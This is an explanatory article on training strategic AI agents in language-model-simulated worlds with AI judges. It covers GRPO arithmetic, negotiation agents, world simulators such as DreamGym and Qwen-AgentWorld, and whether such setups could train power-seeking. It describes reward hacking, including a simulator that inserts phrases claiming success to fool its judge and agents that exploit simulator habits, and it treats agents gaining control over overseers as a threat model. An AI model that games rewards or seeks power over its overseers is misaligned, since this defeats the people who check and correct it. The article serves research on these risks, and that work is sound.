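# Language-model-simulated worlds and AI judges as training environments for strategic agents

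## Reinforcement learning, and why power-seeking has no real training ground

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. DeepMind's programs for Atari games and Go learned this way, and since about 2024 the method has been a standard second stage in training large language models. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large amount of text. In the second, it attempts tasks and learns from the outcomes. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, it rewarded the model for correct answers instead of showing it human-selected solutions. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called R1 "quite influential".

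The answer to a maths problem is easy to check, but the outcome of a negotiation or a sales campaign depends on other people, so an agent (a language model trained to act over many steps) needs somewhere to practise dealing with them. Developers have begun to build simulated worlds for this purpose using other language models. One model writes what happens in the world, others play the people in it, and another grades the result. This is fairly cheap, and no real person gets hurt. It might also let agents rehearse things that nobody can rehearse in reality, such as the large-scale pursuit of power. Whether it can depends on how the training works.

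### One negotiation

Suppose a small candle maker needs 1,000 glass jars and will pay at most $2 a jar. The supplier will not sell below its cost of $1.20 a jar, and neither side knows the other's limit. The candle maker has an agent bargain for it.

Each email from the supplier is an observation, and each reply the agent writes is an action. The agent's policy is the rule that gives every possible next action a probability, based on everything the agent has read and written so far. In a language model, billions of numerical parameters determine this rule. An episode is one complete attempt, from the opening email to a deal, a refusal or the message limit. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as having a hidden state (here the supplier's cost and warehouse stock), a rule for how that state changes after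 each action, and a rule for how much of it the agent sees. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward.

For the jars, a sensible reward is the share of the possible saving that the agent captures:

reward = (2.00 − price) / (2.00 − 1.20)

The agent earns 1 point for a price of 1.20, 0.5 for a price of 1.60, and 0 for a price of 2.00 or for walking away. It loses a full point if it offers more than the firm's limit. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a buyer on essentially this reward in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). A real candle maker could not compute the reward because the supplier keeps its cost secret, but someone who invents the supplier knows that cost and can compute it.

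### Scoring by comparison

One reward by itself does not reveal whether the agent did well. Perhaps 0.4 is a triumph against this supplier, perhaps a blunder. A popular solution, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has the agent run the same task several times from the same starting point and compares the attempts with each other. Each episode's score, its advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

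Suppose four attempts at the jar deal end with no agreement and with prices of 1.84, 1.68 and 1.52 dollars. The rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The update then shifts the parameters so that, in their context, the tokens in the two better attempts become more probable and those in the two worse ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The agent then tries again with the updated parameters. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward in a given situation. Li and colleagues explain that GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

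Every action in an episode gets the same advantage. If the agent was rude in its third email and still got the best price of the four attempts, training reinforces the rudeness as much as the clever opening offer, and this error averages out only over many groups. Each attempt is also compared only with others in its group, so an attempt that earned 0.4 is reinforced here but would be discouraged in a group where the others earned 0.6.

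In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the buyer and the seller both started as the same mid-sized open model, and the products were consumer goods with real prices. Before training, the buyer tended to open close to its limit. With a budget of $56 for one product, it offered $50, received a counter-offer of $60, and went straight to $56. Within about 12 rounds of updates, it had learned to open very low, but for a while sellers walked away and the share of completed deals fell. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and the share of completed deals recovered. From about round 30 it bargained aggressively again, over longer conversations and without losing the deals. For the $56 product, the trained buyer opened at $10 and closed at $30. Average reward on products it had never seen rose from 0.01 to 0.77.

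### What a language model can replace

Three parts of the jar negotiation lie outside the agent, and a language model can take over any of them.

One part is the world, which includes the jars in the warehouse, the truck that arrives late, and the bank balance after the order. A world simulator is a language model that reads the history and the agent's latest action and writes what happens next. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained web-browsing agents inside such a model. Another part is the people the agent deals with, in this case the supplier's sales representative. A language model that plays such a person is called a user simulator. The last part is the grader. If the outcome is a price, the grader can be a line of arithmetic. This is an example of an executable check, a test of the outcome that ordinary code runs. If the firm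 also wants the agent to be courteous and protect the relationship, grading requires reading the emails. An AI judge is a language model that reads them and returns a score, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

Designers mix these freely. Liu and colleagues used a language model only for the seller and calculated the reward with simple arithmetic. Their software intercepted any offer below the seller's own cost, because otherwise the buyer could have learned to provoke such mistakes instead of learning to bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model an even smaller role. In its simulated year of running online shops, fixed rules decide every supplier's price, concession and acceptance, and a language model only puts the decision into words. Fan, Shen and colleagues' reason was that suppliers played entirely by a language model,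 as in an earlier benchmark, respond erratically and are open to manipulation.

### Reward hacking, power, skill and motive

Both precautions guard against reward hacking, which means earning high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. An agent that talks a confused simulated supplier into selling jars at a loss gets a perfect score but learns nothing that would work on a real supplier. Reward hacking doesn't require simulated people. If the reward depends only on the agreed price, an agent can also score well by signing with a fraudster who never ships. About a quarter of the suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* are such fraudsters. Of the 18 models that Fan and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th at avoiding them. The model was being evaluated, not trained, and it made its money honestly under the simulation's rules, but the result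 shows how much a single score can leave out.

The jar buyer is a strategic agent, meaning its success depends on anticipating and influencing other actors. Many strategic agents have no goals beyond their task. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from control because these help with many goals. Bargaining hard over jars is part of the agent's job. But the agent would be seeking power if it tried to become the only one at the firm who can approve payments because that would be useful whatever came next, even if no one lost money right away.

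Power-seeking in this sense requires both the skill to gain power in reality and the motive, or inclination, to try. Someone can have one without the other, as when a brilliant negotiator has no interest in running the firm. The two often grow together in people, but whether they do in AI agents trained on long tasks is disputed. Reinforcement learning can change either, and a rising reward curve does not show which has changed. The buyer's progress seems to involve both. The early drop in its opening offers looks like a change in inclination, since any language model can type "10 dollars". Keeping a seller in the conversation after such an offer looks much more like a skill, and it took several times as long to appear.

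### One world, no second try

Haggling over jars is close to ideal practice material because the deals are short, small and plentiful. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart already uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, and a clumsy offer in one of those negotiations costs little.

An episode in which an agent tries to gain control of an industry, a public institution, or the people who are supposed to oversee the agent would last months or years, and its moves would often be irreversible. Chen and colleagues list irreversible actions and the lack of a reliable reset among the obstacles to training on live websites. The typical accident there is a deleted item, whereas an agent that has tried to bribe an official or wreck a competitor cannot undo the attempt. Rivals, regulators and the agent's own developer would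 also react, remember and prepare for the next attempt, so the second episode would start from a different world. This rules out group-relative scoring, which needs several attempts from the same starting point.

The real-world environments that exist are small. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, had put language models in charge of seven physical vending machines by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and humans restocked the machines. In the company's simulated version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs the business for one simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries, and the score is the average of five separate runs. Fan and colleagues ran 90 simulated years of shopkeeping for a single paper. Four of their 18 models went bankrupt in some of those years,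 but no real creditors lost money because the shops were simulated.

An agent can train separately on the skills that gaining power requires, such as persuasion, bargaining and making money, partly with real people and real markets. This limits how reassuring the lack of a training ground for power-seeking should be. But separate training cannot give the agent experience of combining these skills over a long period against people who have noticed what it is doing and are resisting.

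### The arithmetic of rare success

There is a further obstacle, which would remain even if the attempts were free and harmless. Almost all of them would fail.

Let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p be the agent's chance of succeeding in one episode. In a group of G independent attempts, all fail with probability (1−p)^G, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^G. For p = 0.001 and G = 8, this is 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%. When p is tiny, the probability is very nearly G times p. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to predict when training will stall.

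The other 99.2% of groups contribute nothing. Every reward in them is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) No action becomes more or less probable, so the agent does not even learn to avoid what it did. In the rare group with one success among eight attempts, the agent gets a strong training signal, because the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38.

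| Chance of success per episode | Groups of 8 with any success | Groups of 64 with any success | Average number of episodes until the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.6% | nearly 100% | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.06% | 100,000 |

Larger groups help only in proportion to the number of extra attempts they require. If an episode takes a year, the row for 1 in 1,000 means a thousand years of attempts before the agent first learns anything. A group in which every attempt succeeds is as useless as one in which every attempt fails, because all the attempts get the same reward. A group is most likely to contain both successes and failures when p = 1/2.

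*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that three methods related to GRPO also produce no update from a task without a single correct attempt. This stall happens in practice. Liao and colleagues counted the maths problems that a model never solved during an entire GRPO run, and the share ranged from 1.3% for the strongest of their three models to 40.2% for the weakest. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's relative performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. A better model would fail fewer problems in any case, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the poor performance is due to the missing signal.

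Longer episodes make the problem worse. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) explains that a pass/fail episode conveys at most one bit of information, however long it runs, and conveys the full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the probability of success is 0.001, an episode conveys about a hundredth of a bit on average, even if the agent writes a million tokens or works for a month.

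### Partial rewards and a better start

Two things soften this arithmetic a good deal.

The first is to reward partial success. The jar negotiation does this automatically, because the agent can compare even two mediocre deals by their prices. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a graded reward to train an agent that sold one item to three simulated buyers with different secret budgets. The agent did not have enough messages to haggle with all of them to the end. Its reward was the share of the possible profit it captured, 0 for no deal, and −1 for breaking the rules, such as by selling below cost. In the first 12 updates, the agent mostly stopped selling at a loss, which it had been doing in about a quarter of episodes. From then until update 30, it learned to close more deals, but at poor prices. After that, it learned to find the richest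 buyer (56% of its deals at the start of this phase, 97% by the end) and to hold out for a higher price. If the agent had been rewarded only for a near-perfect sale to the right buyer, it would have had very little to learn from at the beginning.

Graded rewards still give the model nothing to learn from if all eight attempts end without a deal, so at least one attempt has to earn partial credit. The designer also has to know what to measure, which for the jars is the price. For power over an institution, measures such as money raised or allies won are guesses about what leads to the goal, and a good strategist sometimes gives up both for a later advantage. Each measure also creates another opportunity for reward hacking.

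The second is to start from a capable model. The chance p depends as much on the agent as on the task, as the gap between 40.2% and 1.3% illustrates. Raising p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 increases the share of useful groups of eight from 0.8% to 57%. Pre-training does much to raise p, and there is plenty of text about how people have won and kept power, but nobody knows how much training on it raises the odds of a real attempt.

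Reinforcement learning alone may not close the remaining gap. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 256 tries at each maths problem and recorded whether any try succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed this figure, which fell by half a percentage point on average. This suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Adding a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 well-chosen hard problems before each round of trial and error raised the figure by 9.8 points over the starting models. Liao and colleagues got a smaller benefit from hints that the model itself extracted from a reference solution. These results come from small models and school-competition maths, and Cai and colleagues cite other work in which long, careful reinforcement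 learning did extend what a model could do. Both remedies also need an existing correct solution. An experienced buyer could write one for the jars, but for taking control of an industry there are memoirs and case histories, none of which solves the agent's own situation.

So practice becomes productive roughly when the agent already succeeds occasionally. In the real world, that is also when letting it practise would be most dangerous.

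A simulated world avoids the danger of real-world practice and most of the limits on time and number of attempts. Its designer can restart the same morning eight times, run the copies in parallel, skip a quiet month in a sentence, and weaken the opposition until half the attempts succeed. But the agent then learns from what language models write about how suppliers, voters and officials behave. Can this substitute for real-world practice, which nobody can have, and if so, would it produce the skill to gain power, the motive to seek it, or both?

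## Language models that play the environment

Software is the easiest part of a world for a language model to simulate. An ordering system, a search engine or a command line takes in text and returns text, and a model trained on many such exchanges can often produce a plausible reply without running any software. Researchers have therefore tried world simulators mainly on digital tasks, where they can also test whether an agent trained in the simulation can use the real software.

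### One simulated step

Suppose the candle maker's agent can send emails and query the web portal where the jar supplier takes orders. Nobody has programmed the portal, so a world simulator supplies every reply.

The simulator works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it reads before every reply. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give their simulator a prompt with up to five parts. For the jars, the first part would describe the task of imitating the supplier's portal and inbox as faithfully as possible. The second would list the agent's possible actions, such as sending an email, checking the stock or placing an order. The third would set the initial state: 1,400 jars in the warehouse, a cost of $1.20 a jar, and a truck that leaves on Thursdays. The fourth would show the format of the replies through a few sample exchanges. The fifth, the simulation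 instruction, lets the designer dictate events, such as the truck breaking down on Wednesday. One prompt in the paper calls for a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, on which a large software package should download completely and then fail while unpacking.

The episode begins with an email in which the supplier asks for $1.90 a jar. The agent checks the stock, and the portal reports 1,400 jars. The agent offers $1.40 a jar for 1,000 jars. The supplier asks for $1.70 and puts 1,000 jars on hold until the evening. The agent now checks the stock again. The simulator's next output is

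predicted observation at t+1 = f(c, o₀ … oₜ, a₀ … aₜ)

where f is the language model, c the system prompt, o₀ to oₜ everything the agent has seen so far, and a₀ to aₜ everything it has done, including the action it has just taken. The second stock check is the agent's third action, a₂, so the simulator computes f(c, o₀, o₁, o₂, a₀, a₁, a₂).

The correct reply is 400 jars available and 1,000 on hold. A real portal would look up the 400 in a database, but the simulator has only its input text, which doesn't contain that number. It has to find the hold in o₂ and subtract it from the stock. For this reason, many simulators write out their reasoning first, and the agent receives only the finished observation. In one of Zuo and colleagues' examples, the agent requests a page from a web server on its own computer and passes the result to a formatting program. The simulator infers that the server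 never started because a required program is missing. The request therefore gets no response, and the formatter receives no input and stops with a specific error message. In a sample of 129 such reasoning traces, the simulator wrote "Wait!" about ten times per step, usually to correct a detail.

Whatever the simulator writes then joins the history. If it had reported 1,400 jars, later replies would build on that mistake.

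A simulator also samples its words, unlike a program, so the same history can lead to different replies. Eight attempts that start from the same morning may therefore meet a supplier who behaves differently each time. GRPO may then reinforce an attempt only because the supplier happened to concede early. This luck averages out over many groups, but a consistent bias in the simulator does not.

### Where the simulator gets its knowledge

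The cheapest design does not train the simulator. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) prompted OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to simulate office software, an airline's booking system and a shop's order system, a method they call Simia. The prompt contains the list of available tools, the format of their replies, the interaction history and one example episode. For the office tasks, o4-mini first checks whether the action is valid and then writes a result. At the end, it reads the whole episode and gives a reward of 1 or 0, under instructions not to accept the agent's claim that it has finished as proof.

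Such a simulator can invent much of what it returns. In one step from the airline setting, the agent asked for a customer's details, but the example episode contained no such request. The simulator reasoned that it should "generate a reasonable response", took what it could from the reservation under discussion, and made up an email address, a home address in New York, a date of birth and a credit card. This works as long as nothing later depends on the true address.

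Li, Inan and colleagues describe the method as needing no access to the real system's data. However, their prompt for the office tasks has a slot for the test system's data on the task, so for those tasks the simulator works without the software but is still given its data.

Chen and colleagues trained a small model to simulate environments. Their system, DreamGym, starts from recorded episodes in existing benchmarks. A language model annotates each recorded step with an explanation of why the action led to that result, and the simulator, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, learns to produce both the explanation and the result. The simulator works with simplified states. For a shopping site, for example, it lists the items and buttons on the page and leaves out the underlying code. This simplification means the simulator needs little training data. After training on about 10,000 recorded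 steps from a mock shop, it could be used to train an agent that completed more than half of the shop's tasks.

At each step, DreamGym's simulator also receives the task and a few similar past steps retrieved from a growing store of real and simulated experience. It returns the next state and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. When Chen and colleagues removed the history from the input, the simulated episodes drifted off topic.

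The same model also writes new tasks. It starts from tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and it measures this by the variance of the rewards over n attempts:

V = (1/n) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and r̄ is the group mean. With four successes in eight attempts, V is 0.25, the highest possible value. With one success it is about 0.11, and with none or eight it is 0. DreamGym picks tasks with a high V and generates harder variations of them. As the agent improves, the tasks become more difficult. This eases the problem of rare success, provided that the agent can solve some version of the task to begin with. Without the task generator, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 63.9% to 57.3% in the mock shop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on a harder benchmark of website tasks. Removing the simulator's written reasoning did about as much damage.

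Qwen-AgentWorld, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in June 2026, relies on far more data. Zuo and colleagues collected over 10 million episodes from real environments in seven domains: search, command lines, software engineering, Android phones, websites, desktop computers, and tool calls through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Some episodes came from agents working around the clock on automatically generated tasks, some from public recordings and logs, and some from the team's earlier work on agents. The larger of its two simulators has 397 billion parameters.

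The simulator's training had three stages. First, the model learned to predict the recorded observations, along with texts on law, medicine, finance and industrial control, because a simulator of a hospital's computer system needs medical knowledge. Many tool replies repeat the request, so the team ignored 90 to 95% of the text in such replies when computing the training signal. The second stage used about 7,000 examples to teach the model to reason before predicting. In the third, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that resembled the real observation, mostly according to an AI judge. This led to reward hacking, in which the simulator inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. Without correction, it would have told agents practising in it that failed actions had succeeded. Strict checks by ordinary code on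 part of the data helped to counter this.

A newer design turns the simulator into an agent. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) compile recorded episodes into a reference work on how the environment behaves, which the simulator consults before replying. The simulator also keeps a separate record of what is currently true, so the hold on the 1,000 jars would be an entry in a ledger instead of a remark somewhere in the history. Long and colleagues have not yet trained agents in these simulations, but they show why keeping such records matters. When a model was only prompted to simulate a household text game, an agent completed 97% of its tasks in the simulation, but only 3% of the same action sequences worked in the real game.

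### Does the practice carry over?

The usual test is to train one copy of an agent in the simulation and another in the original environment, and then test both in the original. Chen and colleagues did this with three small models on three benchmarks: WebShop, a mock online shop; ALFWorld, the household text game that Long and colleagues also used; and WebArena, a set of everyday tasks on working copies of websites. The "real" environment in these comparisons is therefore the original benchmark software. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the three models after training with GRPO.

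| Benchmark | 80,000 real steps | Simulation only | Simulation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 62.1–66.1% | 59.3–68.3% | 70.5–75.0% |
| ALFWorld | 65.3–79.8% | 62.1–71.0% | 65.0–82.4% |
| WebArena | 6.1–7.3% | 9.1–13.3% | 9.7–13.9% |

In the shop, simulated practice was about as good as real practice. In the household game, it was worse for all three models, by 3 to 9 percentage points. On WebArena, simulation was clearly better, but mainly because training on the original hardly works, since the sites are slow and hard to reset and the agents rarely succeed. Chen and colleagues' headline improvement of over 30% on WebArena is relative. One passage in the paper gives success rates above 30%, but the paper's own results contradict this. The best agent trained purely in simulation, which used proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO, completed only 14.5% of the tasks.

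The most impressive result is in the last column, where agents that had practised in simulation and then took 5,000 real steps (roughly 500 episodes) did better in most cases than agents with 80,000 real steps. They used about 6% as much real data, but that 6% leaves out the recordings of the real environments that the simulator had already learned from.

Li, Inan and colleagues found that training in simulation worked better than training in the real software, even where that software worked well. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on office tasks that involve one application and tested it on tasks that involve two or three. Imitating simulated episodes first raised its score on the two-application tasks from 27.5% to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 64.7% in the simulated office and to 60.8% in the real software. On the three-application tasks, the score rose from 27.3%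 to 34.5% with simulation and to 28.6% with the real software.

Training in the simulation seems to have worked better partly because o4-mini gave more helpful error messages than the real software. When an action failed, the real software returned a short, fixed message. The simulator explained what was wrong, for instance that an appointment overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct its mistake and earn the reward. This departure from the real software helps an agent learn to use office software, but an agent that has only had its failures explained may be poorly prepared for opponents, who seldom explain how to beat them.

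A third comparison suggests what a little reality is worth. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents to write machine-learning programs for data-science competitions. Running each program takes a lot of computing time, so a language model read the program and predicted its score. The results are average positions on the competitions' leaderboards, expressed as percentiles:

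| Training of the 9-billion-parameter agent | Percentile | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | – |
| Predicted scores only | 16.1 | 330 |
| Real scores only | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predicted scores, corrected with about 10% real runs | 21.6 | 349 |

Yang and colleagues obtained both predicted and real scores for about a tenth of the groups. They used these pairs to estimate how predictions typically differed from the real scores, adjusted the other predictions accordingly, and gave the real scores more weight. The adjustment was needed because simply mixing both kinds of score gave only 16.8. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which the predicting model reads records of real experiments and receives new ones during training.

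Simulation replaces most real practice quite well, and adding a small amount of real practice helps a good deal. That practice is easy to get for competition programs or shopping tasks. An agent learning to pursue power over an institution can't get any, so it would have to rely on the weaker method of training only in simulation, with no real practice to correct it.

### A good simulator still needs direction

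Zuo and colleagues first tested their simulator on OpenClaw, an open-source platform on which AI agents do everyday digital chores such as sorting email, scheduling and managing files. The simulator had not been trained on this type of environment. The team derived 4,000 simulated environments from a small number of real episodes by varying the files, accounts and requests. A 35-billion-parameter agent practised in them for up to 50 steps per episode. Its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of such chores, and from 47.9 to 55.0 on a second benchmark. When a general-purpose Qwen model played the environment instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. Since the tasks and the agent were the same, most of the gains are attributable to the specialised simulator.

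Specialised training was not always enough. Tool Decathlon has multi-step tasks across 32 software applications, and a program checks the results. An agent that practised in a plain simulation of such tools did not improve, going from 32.4% to 31.5%. With detailed control instructions for the simulator, it reached 36.1%. On MCPMark, another tool-use benchmark, the plain simulation raised the score from 21.5% to 24.6%, and the controlled one raised it to 33.8%.

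The control instructions specified which errors the simulator should inject, which results it should withhold or spread over several pages, and what state the tools had to be in for the agent to succeed. Some of these instructions made the tasks harder in useful ways, since an agent that has encountered a failed batch operation in training can learn to check for one. Others gave the simulator facts that it would otherwise have had to invent. Zuo and colleagues attribute the failure of the plain simulation to a lack of such grounding, but their experiment does not separate the effect of the added facts from that of the added difficulty. Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, also gave simulators the initial state, the tool descriptions, the domain's rules and specific directions, and used ordinary code to check the outcomes.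 Small agents improved by up to 47 percentage points on three benchmarks that the simulators had not seen, but this result does not isolate the effect of the directions either.

In either case, someone has to know the environment well enough to write the directions. A few recorded sessions would be enough for the supplier's portal. The team took its control instructions for tool use from episodes in which strong agents had already completed the tasks in real environments, so the simulation produced more examples based on existing successes. A designer simulating the takeover of an industry would have only a theory on which to base the directions.

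### Practising in an invented world

Simulated search has two problems of its own. If a language model plays the search engine and makes up facts about real companies, the agent may learn those false facts. If the facts are true, the agent may answer from its pre-training without searching. Zuo and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing entire worlds.

The researchers built 1,000 scenarios. Each rests on a database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up but consistent facts, such as a 2029 smartphone ranking with real brands and imaginary models. Ordinary database queries produced the correct answers, and a language model then wrote questions to match. During training, the simulator received these facts and generated search results and web pages around them. In one scenario, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the simulator generates matching population records and news articles.

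The agents were tested on the actual web with WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent must collect information and fill in a table. The item score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of required entries that the agent found with the share of its own entries that are correct. Practice in the invented worlds raised the score of a 35-billion-parameter agent from 34.0 to 50.3 and that of a much larger agent from 70.1 to 74.0.

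Zuo and colleagues also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 updates, this agent reached 45.6, compared with 50.3 for the one trained only on simulated search results. The comparison covers one model and a short training run. The two agents also cannot have trained on the same questions, because the invented facts are not on the web. Part of the difference may therefore come from better questions rather than from the simulated search engine.

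Practice in a simulated world can be useful even when the world's content is false, which is encouraging for training strategic agents. Facts about imaginary smartphones are useless, but reformulating a query and comparing sources work the same way in the simulated world and the real one. An invented country with invented ministries might likewise teach an agent something about real politics, but only if the invented officials reacted as real ones do. In the search experiment, the simulated environment's reactions mattered a great deal.

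### Agents learn the simulator's habits

The search agents had two tools. One returned a page of results with short snippets, and the other, page extraction, retrieved the full text of a web page. Both agents learned to search more precisely, and their searches fell from about 5 to 3.5 per episode. The agent with the live search engine also reduced its page extractions from 2.5 to 1.5 per episode, because real snippets often contain the answer. The agent in the invented worlds increased its extractions from 2.5 to 4.0.

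The designers planned this by requiring snippets to "tease information without fully answering", so an agent that relied on snippets did badly. The habit of reading more pages was probably a good one here, because the agent that did so also filled in better tables. But the habit reflects a rule that the designers wrote and the live web doesn't follow, and it would be expensive if the agent had to pay for each page.

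The result also shows that the way a simulated world responds can shape what an agent tends to do, as well as how well it does it. Both agents started as the same model, which could already open web pages. Training changed how readily they did so, because of a property of the environment that was not part of any reward. However, an inclination to open web pages is very different from an inclination to seek power.

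Other habits get into a simulation unplanned. If the simulated jar supplier always lowers its price after the third refusal, the agent will learn to refuse three times. If simulated regulators always back down when a company threatens to sue, the agent will learn to threaten. The reward alone doesn't distinguish either tactic from real bargaining skill. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent that practised with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards in training but did worse when other models played the user.

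An agent exploits a simulator when it earns its reward through the simulator's errors or habits. This may be impossible to rule out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem as a simulator ranking one policy above another when their order in reality is the reverse, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. The damage depends on how large the errors are and whether the agent finds them during training.

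### Learning to predict helps with acting

Simulating an environment and acting in it require much of the same knowledge, since both depend on predicting what an action will lead to. Zuo and colleagues tested whether learning to predict an environment also makes a model better at acting in it. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict the next observation. Its score rose from 33.4 to 46.2 on WideSearch and from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On Claw-Eval, which uses a type of environment absent from the training, it rose from 53.6 to 64.9.

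The model's reasoning partly explains this result. When a mail server rejected messages, the untrained model assumed that the server would work out a delivery route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After training, the model correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before looking at the routing, and it fixed the list of recipients. Across the command-line tasks, the share of its explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

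*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a smaller model in the household text game. Learning to predict the game raised the model's success rate from 13.0% to 32.6% without any reward for completing tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone reached 81.0%, and combining the two methods reached 87.9%.

A simulator that could accurately predict how ministries, boards and voters respond to pressure would already have part of the skill an agent needs to influence them, even before any agent had practised inside it. Its prediction training did not reward it for wanting anything, so that training is evidence about its skill but provides little evidence about its motives.

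### Tasks with answers

All of these agents worked on a computer, and their tasks produced results that a grader could check: a product in a basket, a changed file, a table with known entries, a position on a leaderboard. Some of the training rewards came from AI judges, but the researchers could test the finished agents against the original software or a list of correct answers. These tests showed that the agent had learned nothing useful from the plain tool simulation. A simulated struggle for control of a company would produce a rising reward curve just as easily, but researchers would have no original in which to run the same test.

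The environments also did not respond strategically to the agent. A search engine does not detect that someone is trying to outwit it or warn other search engines. Software also responds to the same input in much the same way over time, which makes it possible to learn from recordings. The Qwen team could collect 10 million episodes because computers can produce them continuously. No comparable record exists of attempts to gain power over institutions.

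For the candle maker, the evidence suggests that an agent could learn to use the supplier's portal in a simulation, especially if it then got a few sessions with the real one. There is much less evidence that a simulation could teach it to deal with the sales representative, who has a limit to hide, remembers the last negotiation, and can decide to sell the jars to someone else.

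## Invented facts and accumulating errors in simulated worlds

If the simulated supplier's portal drops the hold on 1,000 jars, the agent may plan around stock that isn't there. If the portal shows an invented discount, the agent may learn to ask for discounts that no real supplier gives. The harm depends on how common such errors are and on whether training steers the agent towards them.

### How often one reply is right

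The simplest test of a simulator is to give it the beginning of a recorded real episode and the agent's next action, then compare its predicted reply with the recorded one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *From Word to World* on five text environments. Three are games with fixed rules: the household game ALFWorld, an elementary-school science game, and a text adventure. The other two are the mock shop WebShop and a large collection of software tool calls. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the recorded text exactly and correctly indicated whether the task was complete.

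| Environment | Best prompted model, no examples | Best prompted model, three examples | Small model trained on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household game | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Science game | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| Text adventure | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Web shop | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| Tool calls | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

The model in the last column has 7 billion parameters and learned from 40,000 recorded episodes of each game, 70,000 of the shop and 160,000 tool calls. Its accuracy in the games hardly improved after the first 20,000 episodes, but its accuracy on tool calls was still rising at 160,000. Some of the low figures are due to exact matching, which counts a prediction as wrong if it gives the right fact in different words. The tool predictions scored 79 out of 100 when measured by word overlap.

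Most real software gives long replies with no single correct wording, so AgentWorldBench, the benchmark that Zuo and colleagues published with *Qwen-AgentWorld*, uses an AI judge. The benchmark has 2,170 test cases from seven kinds of software environment, and each includes the real reply. The judge compares the model's predicted reply with the real one and grades it from 1 to 5 on format, factual correctness, consistency, realism and completeness. File contents and the results of calculations have to match exactly. For details that nobody could guess, such as a time stamp, the judge accepts any plausible value. The score is the average grade, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

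The larger of the team's own simulators had the highest average score among 16 models, 58.71, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 58.25. These scores are averages of a judge's grades, not percentages of correct replies. Zuo and colleagues used the strictest of the three judges they tried, so a more lenient one would have given higher scores, but all three ranked the models in almost the same order. The comparison dates from June 2026, so newer models may do better. Factual correctness had the lowest of the five grades. It improved more than the others when the team trained its simulator, but remained the lowest.

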